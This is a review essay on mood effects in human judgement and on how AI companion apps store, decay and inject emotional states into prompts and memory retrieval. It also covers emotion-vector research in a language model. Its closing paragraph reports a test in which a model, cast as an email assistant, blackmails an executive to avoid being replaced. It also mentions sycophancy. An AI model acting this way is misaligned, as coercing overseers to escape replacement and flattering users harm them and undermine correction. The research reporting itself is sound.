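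Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Alexander and Guenther tested this by telling some people that a mood makes the opposite kind of memory easier to recall, but these people still recalled events that matched their mood. Other researchers asked people to act as if they were in a mood without feeling it. Bullington found no memory effect in these people, but Perrig and Perrig found one. These studies are relevant to a companion whose prompt merely describes a low mood.

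Most of these experiments induced a mood in people, but *Mood-congruent recall and natural mood* (Mayer, McCormick and colleagues) found the effect in three studies of 614 people who were in their natural moods. *Mood-congruent memory revisited* (Faul and LaBar, 2023) reviews cases where people repaired their mood by recalling memories of the opposite kind, and others where people remembered items that matched their mood but had never been on the list.

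Mood-congruent recall also depends on the material. Schwarz calls the effect fragile, and notes that it is harder to find when the material is well organised or forms a story, and easier to find when people relate it to themselves. Mood should therefore affect a friend's scattered recollections of failed restaurants more than a clear set of accounts. People can also resist the effect on purpose. When Bower and Mayer told people to concentrate on learning words that didn't match their mood, the usual advantage for matching words disappeared.

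Bower's other prediction, mood-state dependent memory, has less experimental support. When Bower and Mayer tried to repeat one of his experiments on it, people recalled about as many words from a list learned in the opposite mood as from one learned in the same mood. They conclude in *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval* (1985) that the effect is unreliable in the laboratory, though this doesn't count against mood congruence.

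### Estimates, blame and fairness

Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, studied probability judgements like the one in the café question. They found that people in a good mood think good weather more likely, relative to bad weather, than people in a bad mood do. The effect appeared across several emotions in 202 people, across several tasks in 1,065, and in a statewide sample of 524 outside the laboratory. These are large samples for this field, and the judgements were not about the participants themselves. But the researchers used people's natural moods, so a gloomy temperament could explain both the low mood and the pessimism.

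Mood can also push a judgement the other way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how incidental and integral affect combine, describes an experiment in which people liked funny film clips more after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. In another, students in an unpleasant room rated their lives lower but their housing higher, presumably because it looked good by comparison. Schimmack points out that this study had only 22 participants and that the housing difference wasn't statistically significant.

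The effect of disgust on moral judgement has shrunk the most. Several early experiments suggested that a disgusting smell or taste makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of d = 0.11. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01.

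Sadness made a large difference in an experiment on fairness by Inness, Desmarais and Day, which Gasper and Spencer (2018) describe in *Affective Ingredients*. People learned that they had done 60 per cent of a joint task and then divided the payment. Of those in a happy mood, 84 per cent split it equally, compared with 90 per cent in a neutral mood and 33 per cent in a sad mood. Sad people more often divided it according to the work done. Both ways of dividing the money are defensible, so a large mood effect isn't necessarily an error.

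### How well Forgas's experiments hold up

Forgas's results on thinking style have some independent support. Gasper and Spencer cite Stalder and Cook, who also found that people in a good mood are more inclined to overlook the circumstances behind someone's behaviour, and Sinclair, who found a larger halo effect in happy people. Several recent replication attempts have raised doubts about a related claim, that good moods broaden attention and bad moods narrow it.

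The claim that mood has more influence on judgements of unusual people is less secure. Itoh's failed replication found the reverse pattern for good moods, and there appears to have been no large independent test since. Forgas's samples were often about as small as those in the weather study, and small samples tend to exaggerate published effects. But he did repeat the finding with different materials, and he predicted when mood should have little effect.

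Replication Index argues that if small differences in context can remove an effect, the original experiments should often have failed too, yet journals have published very few failures. This general objection applies when Forgas attributes a missing mood effect to people's strategy. It is weaker when he specifies the context in advance, as he did with the odd couples, than when someone proposes it afterwards to explain a failure.

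### Why valence is not enough

Most of these studies compare good moods with bad ones, but two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects. Lerner and Keltner tested this in *Beyond Valence* (2000) and *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001). Fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people made optimistic estimates and were more willing to gamble, much like happy people.

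Lerner and Keltner explain the difference by appraisals, the interpretations of a situation that go with each emotion. Someone who is afraid feels uncertain and not in control, while someone who is angry tends to feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. They say these attitudes carry over to unrelated matters, and they call this effect an appraisal tendency. A frightened friend would put the café's chances low, while an angry friend might think anyone determined enough could make it work.

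Lerner and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly a thousand Americans shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Participants led to focus on their anger estimated lower risks than those led to focus on their fear. Some of the questions were about terrorism, so part of this emotion was integral to the judgement, but the two unpleasant emotions still had different effects.

*The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) found that, across 68 samples and 9,544 people, fear had an average correlation of 0.22 with taking fewer risks and estimating risks as higher. That is roughly a *d* of 0.45, which is larger than the memory effects. However, the analysis includes people with anxiety disorders and studies that measured fear without inducing it, so the figure isn't purely an effect of incidental fear. The results also varied widely between studies.

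Certainty also affects other judgements. Gasper and Spencer describe work by Tiedens and Linton, who found that people feeling certain emotions, such as anger and contentment, paid less attention to the quality of an argument than people feeling uncertain ones, such as worry and surprise. They found the same difference between sadness with certainty and sadness without it. A gloomy friend who feels sure that things will go badly might therefore read the business plan less carefully than one who is worried.

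A study that treats all unpleasant feelings as one group can therefore miss real effects. Suppose frightened friends lower their estimate for the café by 10 points and angry friends raise theirs by 10. With equal numbers of each, the average change for "negative mood" is zero, even though everyone's judgement has changed. Sorting people by arousal wouldn't separate the two groups either, since arousal can be high in both fear and anger.

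Schwarz and Clore add that angry people usually know what they are angry about, so they are less likely to attribute the feeling to something else. They suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into irritability and is no longer linked to its original cause. The friend may therefore judge the café more fairly while still angry about the parking fine than an hour later, when only irritability remains.

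### People who advise and assess others

Researchers have also studied how mood affects people who interview, diagnose or sentence others. Baron (1993), in *Interviewers' Moods and Evaluations of Job Applicants*, put students in good or bad moods and had them interview an applicant who was secretly working with him. Mood affected their ratings when the applicant's qualifications were ambiguous, but had little effect when the applicant was clearly strong or weak, as the affect infusion model would predict. However, the interviewers were students with no real job to offer.

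Estrada, Isen and Young (1997) studied practising doctors in *Positive Affect Facilitates Integration of Information and Decreases Anchoring in Reasoning among Physicians*. They gave some doctors a small packet of sweets to improve their mood and asked all of them to think aloud about a patient with liver disease. The doctors given sweets considered liver disease sooner than the others and were less attached to their first ideas. Their better mood changed how they reasoned, but there is no sign that it made them more optimistic about the patient.

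This result complicates the idea that low moods make people more careful. Gasper and Spencer list it with other evidence that sad people are more prone than happy people to anchoring, or staying too close to the first figure or idea they consider. They also cite one failure to replicate the difference. If the user asking about the café mentions a 50 per cent chance of success, a sad friend might stay closer to that figure than a happy one would, whether or not it is too high.

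Evidence from real decisions is less direct, because researchers don't set the assessor's mood. *Rainy Weather and Medical School Admission Interviews* (Redelmeier and Baxter, 2009) compared the interview scores of nearly 3,000 applicants to the University of Toronto. Those interviewed on rainy days scored about 1 per cent lower, a difference that could still keep a borderline applicant out. But the researchers didn't measure the interviewers' moods, and the evidence that weather barely affects mood makes it doubtful that mood was the reason.

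*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) examined juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 and found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. The effect came mainly from judges who had studied at that university, and it fell mostly on black defendants.

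This study is the strongest evidence here that incidental emotion can change a professional's verdict, because the football result was irrelevant to every defendant's case and judges without a personal connection to the team serve as a comparison group. However, Eren and Mocan inferred the judges' emotions from the scores, so they can't tell whether the judges were sad or angry.

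## How a companion stores, updates and reuses an emotional state

A companion's developers don't have to infer its emotional state, as Eren and Mocan did with the judges, because their own software calculates it.

The calculation runs in a loop. The software first appraises the latest exchange by estimating how pleasant or unpleasant it was for the companion, then moves the stored state towards that estimate and saves the result. If the user leaves for a day, the state may fade or stay the same. When the user returns, the software turns the state into words and adds them to the prompt, and the model generates a reply. That reply can become part of the next exchange to be appraised, so a companion's mood can help sustain itself.

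### Appraising an exchange

Subaharan appraises exchanges with VADER, a word-list sentiment scorer. He uses VADER's overall score as a proxy for valence, the absolute value of that score for arousal, and the difference between the positive and negative scores for dominance. An angry message and a frightened one can get the same three values if their words are equally negative, although anger and fear push people's estimates of risk in opposite directions. A calm message about the café may also lower the companion's valence just because it contains words like "failure" and "loss".

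Other systems take the companion's personality into account. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town of 25 characters, each with a lasting state made up of pleasure (the paper's term for valence), arousal and dominance. The characters have no users and give no advice, but the published examples show every step of the loop. After each pair of remarks, the software adjusts both speakers' states. Less often, once enough important events have built up, a language model reviews a character's memories and proposes a further change that suits the character's personality.

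The same conversation can leave two characters in opposite moods. In one example, a grocer called Tom and a pharmacist called John discuss rumours that a man Tom dislikes will run for mayor. Tom's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72 because he enjoys sharing his dislike, while John's falls from 0.22 to −0.07.

In Qin and colleagues' system, Auri's simulated activities change its mood, and its mood influences which activity comes next, so both can keep changing while the user is away. Low energy gives more weight to bodily needs such as rest, and in one example low valence and arousal lead to withdrawn, self-focused behaviour.

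### Updating the stored value

The simplest update rule moves the state part of the way towards the latest appraisal:

a′ = a + α(e − a)

Here *a* is the stored value, *e* is the appraisal and *a′* is the new stored value. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves toward the appraisal. With α = 0.3, a neutral companion that gets an appraisal of −0.6 moves to −0.18, and a second appraisal of −0.6 takes it to about −0.31. A small α makes the state change slowly, like a mood. When α is 1, the new value equals the latest appraisal.

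Subaharan's second rule adds momentum. It keeps track of *v*, the amount by which the state changed on the previous turn, and carries a share μ of that change forward:

v′ = μv + (1 − μ)(e − a)

a′ = a + v′

Momentum can move the state to values that nothing in the conversation explains. Suppose μ is 0.8 and a neutral companion has five exchanges appraised at −0.5, followed by five neutral ones. After the fifth unpleasant exchange the state is −0.69, lower than any of the appraisals. After the five neutral exchanges it is +0.18, although nothing pleasant has happened. A user who then asked about the café would be talking to a companion that was mildly cheerful only because of the update rule.

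Subaharan tested both rules in a fixed 25-turn philosophical conversation that turns hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. He ran four versions five times each. He counted a run as a recovery if valence rose above zero after reaching its lowest point. He also measured hysteresis, the area between the state's path down and its path back up, which is larger when the state depends more on its own history.

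| Version | Runs that recovered | Usual turn of recovery | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 of 5 | none | 0 |
| Simple rule | 5 of 5 | 14 | 4.36 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 6.85 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | none | 21.19 |

The version without a stored state never recovered because its valence stayed near zero throughout, so there was no real fall to recover from. The other version that never recovered, with μ = 0.95, fell and stayed low, largely because of the arithmetic of the momentum rule. Under a constant appraisal, the rule makes the state swing back and forth, and each turn multiplies the size of the swings by √μ. The swings take about 6 turns to halve when μ is 0.8, but about 27 when it is 0.95, which is longer than the whole conversation.

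The simple rule's result is more informative. Subaharan set α to 1, so this version used only the latest appraisal, like the version with no stored state, but it also wrote the state into the prompt. The mood in the prompt is therefore probably why the two behaved differently, presumably because it changed the wording of the replies that VADER then scored.

However, the evidence is thin. Subaharan used one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and one scripted conversation. VADER is a coarse measure of emotion, and each version had only five runs, although the runs gave very similar results. Most importantly, the test measured the stored number, not the model's judgements, so a companion could recover on schedule and still give worse advice while its valence was low.

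### When replies feed the mood

VADER reads the model's reply together with the user's message, so a gloomy reply can lower the next appraisal. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Let *u* be the user's contribution to the appraisal, and suppose that the reply adds a share *g* of the companion's current state:

e = u + g·a

With the simple rule, the state stops changing when the appraisal equals the stored value, so that u + g·a = a. It therefore settles at

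a = u/(1 − g)

Suppose the user is mildly worried about the café, so that *u* is −0.3 on every turn, and α is 0.3. Without feedback, the companion's state settles at −0.3. With *g* = 0.5, it settles at −0.6, although the user is no gloomier. With this feedback, a companion starting from neutral would reach about −0.48 after ten turns.

Feedback also slows recovery. Each turn multiplies the state's distance from its settling point by 1 − α(1 − g), which is 0.7 without feedback and 0.85 with it. A disturbance therefore takes about 1.9 turns to halve without feedback and about 4.3 turns with it.

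Lowering α makes the mood change more slowly, which would delay gloom but not prevent it, because α doesn't appear in the formula for where the state settles. The settling point depends on *g* and moves further from neutral as *g* approaches 1. If *g* is 1 or above, the state keeps moving until it reaches the end of the scale.

Subaharan didn't estimate *g*. Its value in real companions could be small, or negative if a model told that it feels low responds with extra warmth. *g* also depends on what the software appraises. If the software reads only the user's messages, a gloomy reply from the companion can lower the companion's mood only by first making the user gloomier.

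### What happens between sessions

Both of Subaharan's rules measure time in turns rather than hours. If an app saved such a state when the user left and did nothing else, the effect of a bad last exchange on Monday would still be there a month later.

The characters in Fu and colleagues' town calm down as time passes, even when nobody talks to them. Their states fade towards neutral according to a half-life, the time a state takes to lose half its strength:

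a(t + Δt) = a(t) · 2^(−Δt/T)

Here Δt is the elapsed time and *T* is the half-life, which Fu and colleagues set at 120 minutes. A companion at −0.6 at ten in the evening would be at −0.3 by midnight and about −0.01 by ten the next morning. With a half-life of 24 hours, it would still be at −0.42 that morning. The half-life therefore largely determines whether Monday's mood can affect Tuesday's advice. Fu and colleagues simulated only 12 hours, so their results don't show how a state changes from one day to the next.

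Auri has a nightly rest that moves its energy, valence and arousal part of the way back to their starting values, so the effects of a bad day can carry over to the next, but less strongly.

An app doesn't need to keep recalculating a companion's mood while nobody is using it. It can calculate the current mood when the user comes back, but this shortcut can go wrong. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined an older mood component from ZifaCorp, a company that develops companion technology. The component treats mood like a weight on a damped spring. Events push the mood around, and it then returns to a resting point set by the companion's personality. The shortcut's results differed from those of a second-by-second calculation by as much as 0.335 on a scale from −1 to 1. An error of that size could bring a companion back at −0.6 when it should have been near −0.27, so the user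 would get advice from a companion whose mood had been made lower by a programming error.

### Turning the number into words

Auri's software converts energy, valence and arousal into labels such as "tired" and adds them to the description of its personality in the prompt. *Deco* (2026) gives a user's cherished physical object a digital character. This companion also has a mood that fades over time, and it shows users labels such as "Feeling Tired". *Deco* restricts the companion's unprompted messages to positive or neutral states so that it doesn't become a nuisance. This doesn't apply to replies, so a user who has received no gloomy messages all day could still ask about the café while the companion's mood is low.

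Fu and colleagues produce a much fuller description. They start with 264,705 speech clips that people had rated for pleasure, arousal and dominance and labelled with an emotion. The software finds the three clips closest to a character's current state and takes their labels. A language model then uses the labels, the character's personality and recent events to write a vivid paragraph about how the character feels.

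The paragraph can include claims about people and events as well as a feeling. After Tom and John's conversation, Tom's paragraph described their shared disdain for "Sam's scheming ways", though the two had only exchanged rumours about him. Later that day, Tom's state was pleasant, alert and very much in control, but the nearest clips gave the label "surprise". The new paragraph said that a switch of suppliers had surprised even Tom, although he and John had arranged it themselves. The model seems to have invented the surprise to fit the label.

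In a state-swap test, a tester who changes the stored valence needs to check what else changes in the prompt. Low valence might reach the model as "you feel a bit low", which describes only a mood, or as "you feel uneasy about the user's reckless plan", which already contains a judgement of the café plan.

Plain numbers have drawbacks too. When Fu and colleagues gave one model the raw coordinates instead of the paragraph, its score for emotional continuity fell by 1.94 points out of 10, but its score for how well its emotions suited the situation rose by 1.61. A single model judged both.

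### Whether a stored mood improves replies

Designers add these states mainly to make companions seem consistent, and there is some evidence that they do. Two studies tested Auri on different people, one with 54 users over 14 days and the other with 42 users over 7 days. In the shorter study, users also tried a version that only remembered facts. They rated their emotional experience at 3.67 out of 5 with the full system and 3.24 with the simpler one, where 3 meant no change. The comparison isn't quite even, because they used the full system for five days and the simpler one for only two.

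In interviews, 16 of 18 participants complained about breaks in continuity in the reduced versions. One said the companion was "sad one minute and suddenly happy the next". People also told Auri about their problems, and Qin and colleagues give the example of asking how to manage stress before an exam. They describe the pleasant meal that lifts Auri's mood as "reducing negative bias", but they didn't measure whether Auri's low mood had biased anything.

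Fu and colleagues found that the benefit of giving a character an emotional state depends on the model. They had other language models judge their characters against ones with no emotional state. With GPT-5.2, one judge's score for emotional continuity rose from 2.1 to 6.7 out of 10, and its score for believability from 4.4 to 8.1. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, continuity also improved, but believability fell from 4.8 to 3.5. Fu and colleagues suspect that smaller models treat a description of an emotion as an instruction to exaggerate it.

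All three judges found that Grok-4 became slightly less empathetic. Fu and colleagues suggest that it may have focused too much on its own state and too little on the other character's. If a companion did this, a low mood could affect its advice by distracting it from what the user had said, even without making it more pessimistic.

The tests by Fang and colleagues separate a companion's mood from its memory more clearly. The older ZifaCorp component estimates how the user's message affects the companion, updates the companion's mood and adds a short block of text to the prompt. The block names an emotion and its intensity and gives a hint about style. Fang and colleagues compared replies with and without this block when the model received either the full transcript of earlier conversations or structured memory, which consists of organised summaries, remembered episodes and facts about the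 user. DeepSeek, another language model, judged the replies.

The table shows how much the mood block changed the scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. Emotional intelligence is scored from 1 to 5. The other figures are changes in the share of replies that passed, so 0.05 means five percentage points.

| Model and ability | Change with full transcript | Change with structured memory |
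|---|---|---|
| Claude, using the persona | +0.088 (0.026 to 0.158) | −0.026 (−0.114 to 0.061) |
| Claude, following preferences on content | +0.049 (0.000 to 0.098) | −0.020 (−0.069 to 0.029) |
| Claude, following preferences on style | +0.057 (0.016 to 0.098) | +0.004 (−0.045 to 0.053) |
| Claude, telling fiction from reality | +0.020 (−0.020 to 0.060) | 0.000 (−0.040 to 0.040) |
| Claude, emotional intelligence | +0.077 (−0.212 to 0.372) | −0.119 (−0.397 to 0.141) |
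| Gemini, emotional intelligence | −0.346 (−0.696 to −0.032) | −0.003 (−0.272 to 0.269) |

Adding the mood block to a model that already had structured memory did not measurably improve any of the five abilities. For the two kinds of preference, the intervals rule out a gain of more than about three to five points. The emotional intelligence test had only 52 cases, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Three other models also showed small changes on that test that could easily be due to chance.

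With only the transcript, the block helped Claude and harmed Gemini. But Claude's clear gains were in using the persona and following style preferences, while Gemini's loss was in emotional intelligence, where Claude's result was too uncertain to show whether it improved or got worse. The two models may therefore differ less than these opposite overall effects suggest.

Fang and colleagues think the mood component adds little to structured memory because a model can already infer a suitable tone from the history stored there. They didn't test this explanation directly. Several of them work for ZifaCorp, which makes a negative finding about the company's own component more believable.

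The mood block could still affect judgement, because these results average over all the moods that came up in the tests. If a low mood made the companion too pessimistic about the café and a high mood made it too optimistic, the average might barely change. The tests also scored how well replies used what was known about the companion and the user, not whether an estimate was sound.

Structured memory itself had a clearer benefit, raising emotional intelligence scores across four models by 0.42 points from an average of 3.70. Mem0, a competing memory system, also did better than the full transcript, and retrieving exact excerpts from old conversations worked better than either system for following preferences. But structured memory made Gemini ten percentage points worse at telling fiction from reality. Fang and colleagues warn that a summary can leave out that a statement was part of a role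 play. A note that the companion had a bad Monday could lose its context in the same way.

Fang and colleagues also built a newer system, DyAffect, which tracks the user's mood separately from the companion's. For the user's mood, an elaborate running estimate did no better than an average of the last three observations, winning 12 comparisons, losing 20 and tying 28. Under their design rule, the companion's own state "may influence character style only". The estimate of the user's mood can affect how certain a reply sounds and what it tries to achieve, but the companion's mood is not supposed to change its beliefs about the user. A companion that followed this rule could sound low while still giving the café a 50 per cent chance. Fang and colleagues didn't test whether a model follows the rule.

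### Companions on sale

Some companies document emotional states in products that are already available, though these products differ a good deal from Auri. Casio sells Moflin, a small furry robot whose simulated emotions move around a map that includes happy, calm, anxious and lonely. Its emotions become more positive when people pat or talk to it and more negative when they neglect or startle it. Owners can check its current feelings in an app. Casio says that Moflin has no actual emotions like a human's and doesn't understand speech. It responds with movements and sounds, so it can't give advice.

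Convai is a platform on which developers build talking characters. Its *State Of Mind* documentation describes a wheel of emotions for each character, such as joy, fear and anger, that lights up as a conversation changes. Developers can use it to check that a character reacts as they intended. The documentation doesn't mention keeping the emotional state between sessions, so it may not carry over.

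Replika is closer to the companion in the café case, because people talk to it in words over long periods. Replika's help page *What is XP and how does it work?* tells users that more interaction means "a happier Replika with a better mood". Another Replika help page says the chatbot has no thoughts, feelings or self-awareness. According to *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, last updated in January 2025, the chatbot's mood depends on what users say, how often they chat and how many gifts or coins they give it.

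None of these pages explains whether Replika's mood goes into the prompt or only appears on the screen. If it goes into the prompt, a user who buys the chatbot a gift before asking about the café might get a more hopeful answer than one who doesn't.

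## How a stored state can reach the companion's judgements

A stored valence of −0.6 can't lower a companion's estimate for the café until the app uses it. The app can describe the mood in the prompt or use it to select which memories go into the prompt. Either way, the model processes the resulting text, and researchers have found representations of emotion inside models that can change what the models choose.

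### A mood described in the prompt

The simplest way to pass a stored state to the model is to add a line such as "you feel downcast today" to its prompt. The model then generates a plausible continuation. It has learned from human writing how downcast people talk, and its developers have trained it to write the part of one character, the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

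Downcast characters tend to speak flatly, expect plans to fail and take silence as rejection. A model that continues this pattern could give the café worse odds because a downcast character would. The model only has to have learned that gloomy people make gloomy predictions. It doesn't need biased recall, as in Bower's explanation of human mood effects, or a feeling mistaken for evidence, as in Schwarz's. If gloom and pessimism go together more often in stories than in real people, the effect could be larger than the human one.

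*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such descriptions work, using tasks that psychologists give to people. The models completed word fragments, recalled words from a list of pleasant and unpleasant ones, described invented memories and finished ambiguous stories. The best prompts combined an instruction with a few examples of emotional writing. With these prompts, one small model's open-ended answers matched the intended emotion 87 per cent of the time. When it had to pick its current emotion from a list, it always picked the intended one.

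The ambiguous stories resemble the question about the sister's silence. But the 87 per cent also includes the invented memories and the model's descriptions of its own feelings. Another model scored the answers by the emotion they expressed, so a high score could reflect sad wording as well as sad interpretations.

Prompts also gave poor control over the strength of the emotion. Modifiers like "slightly" and "strongly" changed how intense the tone seemed, but not how closely the words in the fragment and recall tasks matched the emotion. A companion might therefore sound gloomier at −0.6 than at −0.3 without being any more pessimistic about the café.

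The mood line may also have no effect on the judgement. A model may treat it as an instruction about style, especially if the prompt also asks for honest advice, and keep its estimate for the café at 50 per cent while sounding tired. Or the mood may affect the judgement in an unexpected way. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that joy could make models worse at resisting false information in a question and less careful about privacy. Anger made their output more toxic but made them less likely to leak information. So a cheerful companion might accept the user's mistaken belief that the landlord pays for repairs without being especially optimistic about cafés.

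### Memories chosen by mood

After months of conversation, a companion has more memories than the app can usefully put in one prompt, so the software selects some of them through a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most systems look for memories on the same topic as the user's message. The companion's mood can affect the selection if the software also ranks memories higher when their emotion matches that mood.

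Huang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG*, built an early system of this kind for chatbots that play fictional characters. A language model scores every message and every memory from 1 to 10 on eight emotions, including joy, fear, sadness and anger. The software compares the message with each memory on both emotion and topic, then puts the ten closest memories in the prompt. One version ranks memories by topic and emotion together. Another first finds memories on the right topic, then reorders them by emotion.

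Huang and colleagues took the idea from Bower's 1981 work and describe it as mood-dependent memory. But their system matches the emotional content of a memory to a present emotion, which is mood congruence, the better supported of Bower's two predictions. The present emotion comes from the user's message, not a stored mood, so an anxious question about the café would bring back anxious memories whether the companion's own valence was −0.6 or +0.6.

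A developer could easily use the stored mood instead. Suppose the software gives each memory the score

score = r + λ(1 − |s − v|/2)

Here *r* is the memory's relevance to the question, from 0 to 1, *s* is the companion's stored valence, *v* is the valence of the memory, and λ sets how much emotional match counts. In an example with invented numbers, the companion remembers that the user's last business closed after a year (relevance 0.70, valence −0.7) and that the user's market stall once sold out every weekend for a summer (relevance 0.75, valence +0.7). With λ = 0.4 and *s* = −0.6, the closed business scores 1.08 and the stall 0.89. If *s* is +0.6 instead, they score 0.84 and 1.13.

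If the prompt has room for only one memory, the model gets the closure on a low day and the stall on a good day. Both memories are accurate, so checking the prompt for errors would find none. In this example, the two memories are almost equally relevant, so any λ above about 0.08 puts the closure first on the low day.

This resembles Bower's network, in which sadness makes sad memories easier to retrieve. The version that filters by topic first is even closer to Forgas's reply to Bower's critics, which was that mood adds activation to ideas that something else has already primed. The question about the café narrows the search to memories of businesses, and the mood then makes memories of failed businesses easier to retrieve.

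The differences could make the software's bias stronger than a person's. In Bower's network, sadness makes happy memories harder to recall but doesn't remove them. Retrieval software has a cut-off, and a memory just below it doesn't reach the model. People in a low mood sometimes turn to happier memories without prompting, while software does this only if someone has programmed it to. But in Bower's network, mood also affects what people notice and how they interpret it, whereas a retrieval rule affects only which memories reach the model.

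Huang and colleagues tested whether their characters kept the right personalities, not whether they made good judgements. On one set of 32 characters, a large Qwen model matched the full personality type of 15 with emotional retrieval and 11 with retrieval by topic alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with emotional retrieval, matching 14 instead of 16. Huang and colleagues suggest their results support Bower's theory, but their software recalls matching memories because they designed it to, so its success isn't evidence about how human memory works.

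A later system, *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026), selects 30 emotional memories by topic and keeps the ten with the greatest emotional strength. In three invented conflicts, it retrieved an average of 9.3 of the ten memories the researchers had marked as critical, compared with 5.0 when memories were selected by topic alone. Human raters slightly preferred the resulting replies, but the differences between pairs of systems weren't statistically significant. A rule like this would favour memories of both the closure and the sold-out stall if both were intense, whatever the companion's mood.

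An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a valence term that gives negative memories 1.5 times the weight of equally strong positive ones. A companion that used this rule might be too pessimistic about the café every day. A state-swap test wouldn't detect this, because the rule would give the memory of the closed business the same extra weight whether the stored state was −0.6 or +0.6.

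*ENPMR-Bench* (2026) tests memory retrieval based on the user's emotional needs. In one example, a user feels cut off from other people, and the software retrieves a memory about a relationship to help them feel connected. This could bring back a warm memory when the user feels low, whereas mood matching would favour a sad one.

None of these systems ranks memories by how well they match the companion's own mood, although Fu and colleagues' characters store an emotion with each memory. An app that ranked memories by mood would depend on accurate emotional records. *MemEmo* (2026) tested current memory systems on emotional reasoning and tracking, and all scored below 45 per cent overall. Even a correct emotional match can retrieve the wrong event, because different episodes can share the same emotion (*Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, 2026). For example, a companion in a low mood might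 bring up the death of the user's dog when the user had asked about the café.

### Emotion representations inside the model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a link between emotional text and a model's choices inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer Anthropic models have since overtaken. They made a list of 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.)

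For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. For sadness, for example, this left the pattern that distinguished sad stories from the rest. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral conversations, because these could be unrelated to emotion. This produced 171 emotion vectors.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although almost nothing else in the message changed.

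To see whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers gave the model pairs of activities from a set of 64 and asked which it preferred. They then ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to be less keen on those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

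The researchers then added one of 35 vectors to the model's activations while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, the model would now choose an activity over a previously equal rival about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also changed it most when added.

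This is good evidence that the vectors influence choices. But the researchers added each vector while the model was processing the activity, as if the activity were blissful or hostile, which is closer to integral affect than to a mood from another source. The steering was also strong, at half the typical size of the model's activations at that point, and a line about feeling downcast may shift those activations far less. The experiment also tested what the model would prefer to do, which is different from judging how likely a café is to survive.

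A prompt about a married couple comes closer to showing how a mood would spread. The user, married for ten years, says things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The rest of the message, about a big anniversary party the next day, is identical in both versions. Models process text through a series of layers. In the later layers, the difference between the versions in the "happy" vector peaked early in the identical words about the party and continued at a low level through the rest. It was also pronounced just before the reply began.

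So earlier emotional wording can change how a model processes later text that has no such wording. In this example the change is appropriate, because a party during a difficult time in a marriage calls for different advice. But the same mechanism would produce a bias if it carried the companion's bad Monday into the question about the café. Berg and Kaiser's experiment with meaningless zones is better evidence that this can happen, because the emotional signal there was irrelevant to the choice.

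Across eight prompts, the activity of the emotion vectors at the last token before a reply correlated at 0.87 with their activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. The reply's emotional direction seems to be set before the model generates the first word, though eight prompts are few, and the researchers measured the emotion in the reply rather than its conclusions.

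The model also separated the user's emotion from the assistant's. Its emotion representations at the end of the user's message and just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11. Zare notes that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. It can therefore represent an excited user and a downcast companion at the same time, so the companion's gloom need not distort its reading of the user's feelings.

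In all eight prompts, the "loving" vector rose before the reply, whatever emotion the user had expressed. This tendency towards a caring answer may counteract a low mood in the prompt. The model's usual state isn't neutral either, because the later stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less so. A stored valence of zero may therefore not give a neutral judgement, so a tester should also ask about the café with no mood in the prompt.

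### Agreeing with the user

Emotion vectors can also affect advice by changing how readily the model agrees. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sofroniew and colleagues linked positive vectors such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Suppressing these vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

A happy companion that agrees too readily with the user could appear to show mood congruence. If the user loves the café plan, the companion will give it better odds, as mood congruence predicts. But if the user is convinced that the café will fail and only wants confirmation, the companion will give it worse odds. To tell the two effects apart, a tester could run the state swap once with a hopeful user and once with a doubtful one.

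The harsher companion isn't necessarily more accurate. It might point out a real problem in the accounts that a happy companion would have passed over, or it might give the same 50 per cent estimate more rudely.

Stronger emotion doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive over an affair to avoid being replaced. Moderate steering towards anger made blackmail more common. Strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. If stored states work similarly, a result at −0.6 may not show what would happen at −0.9.

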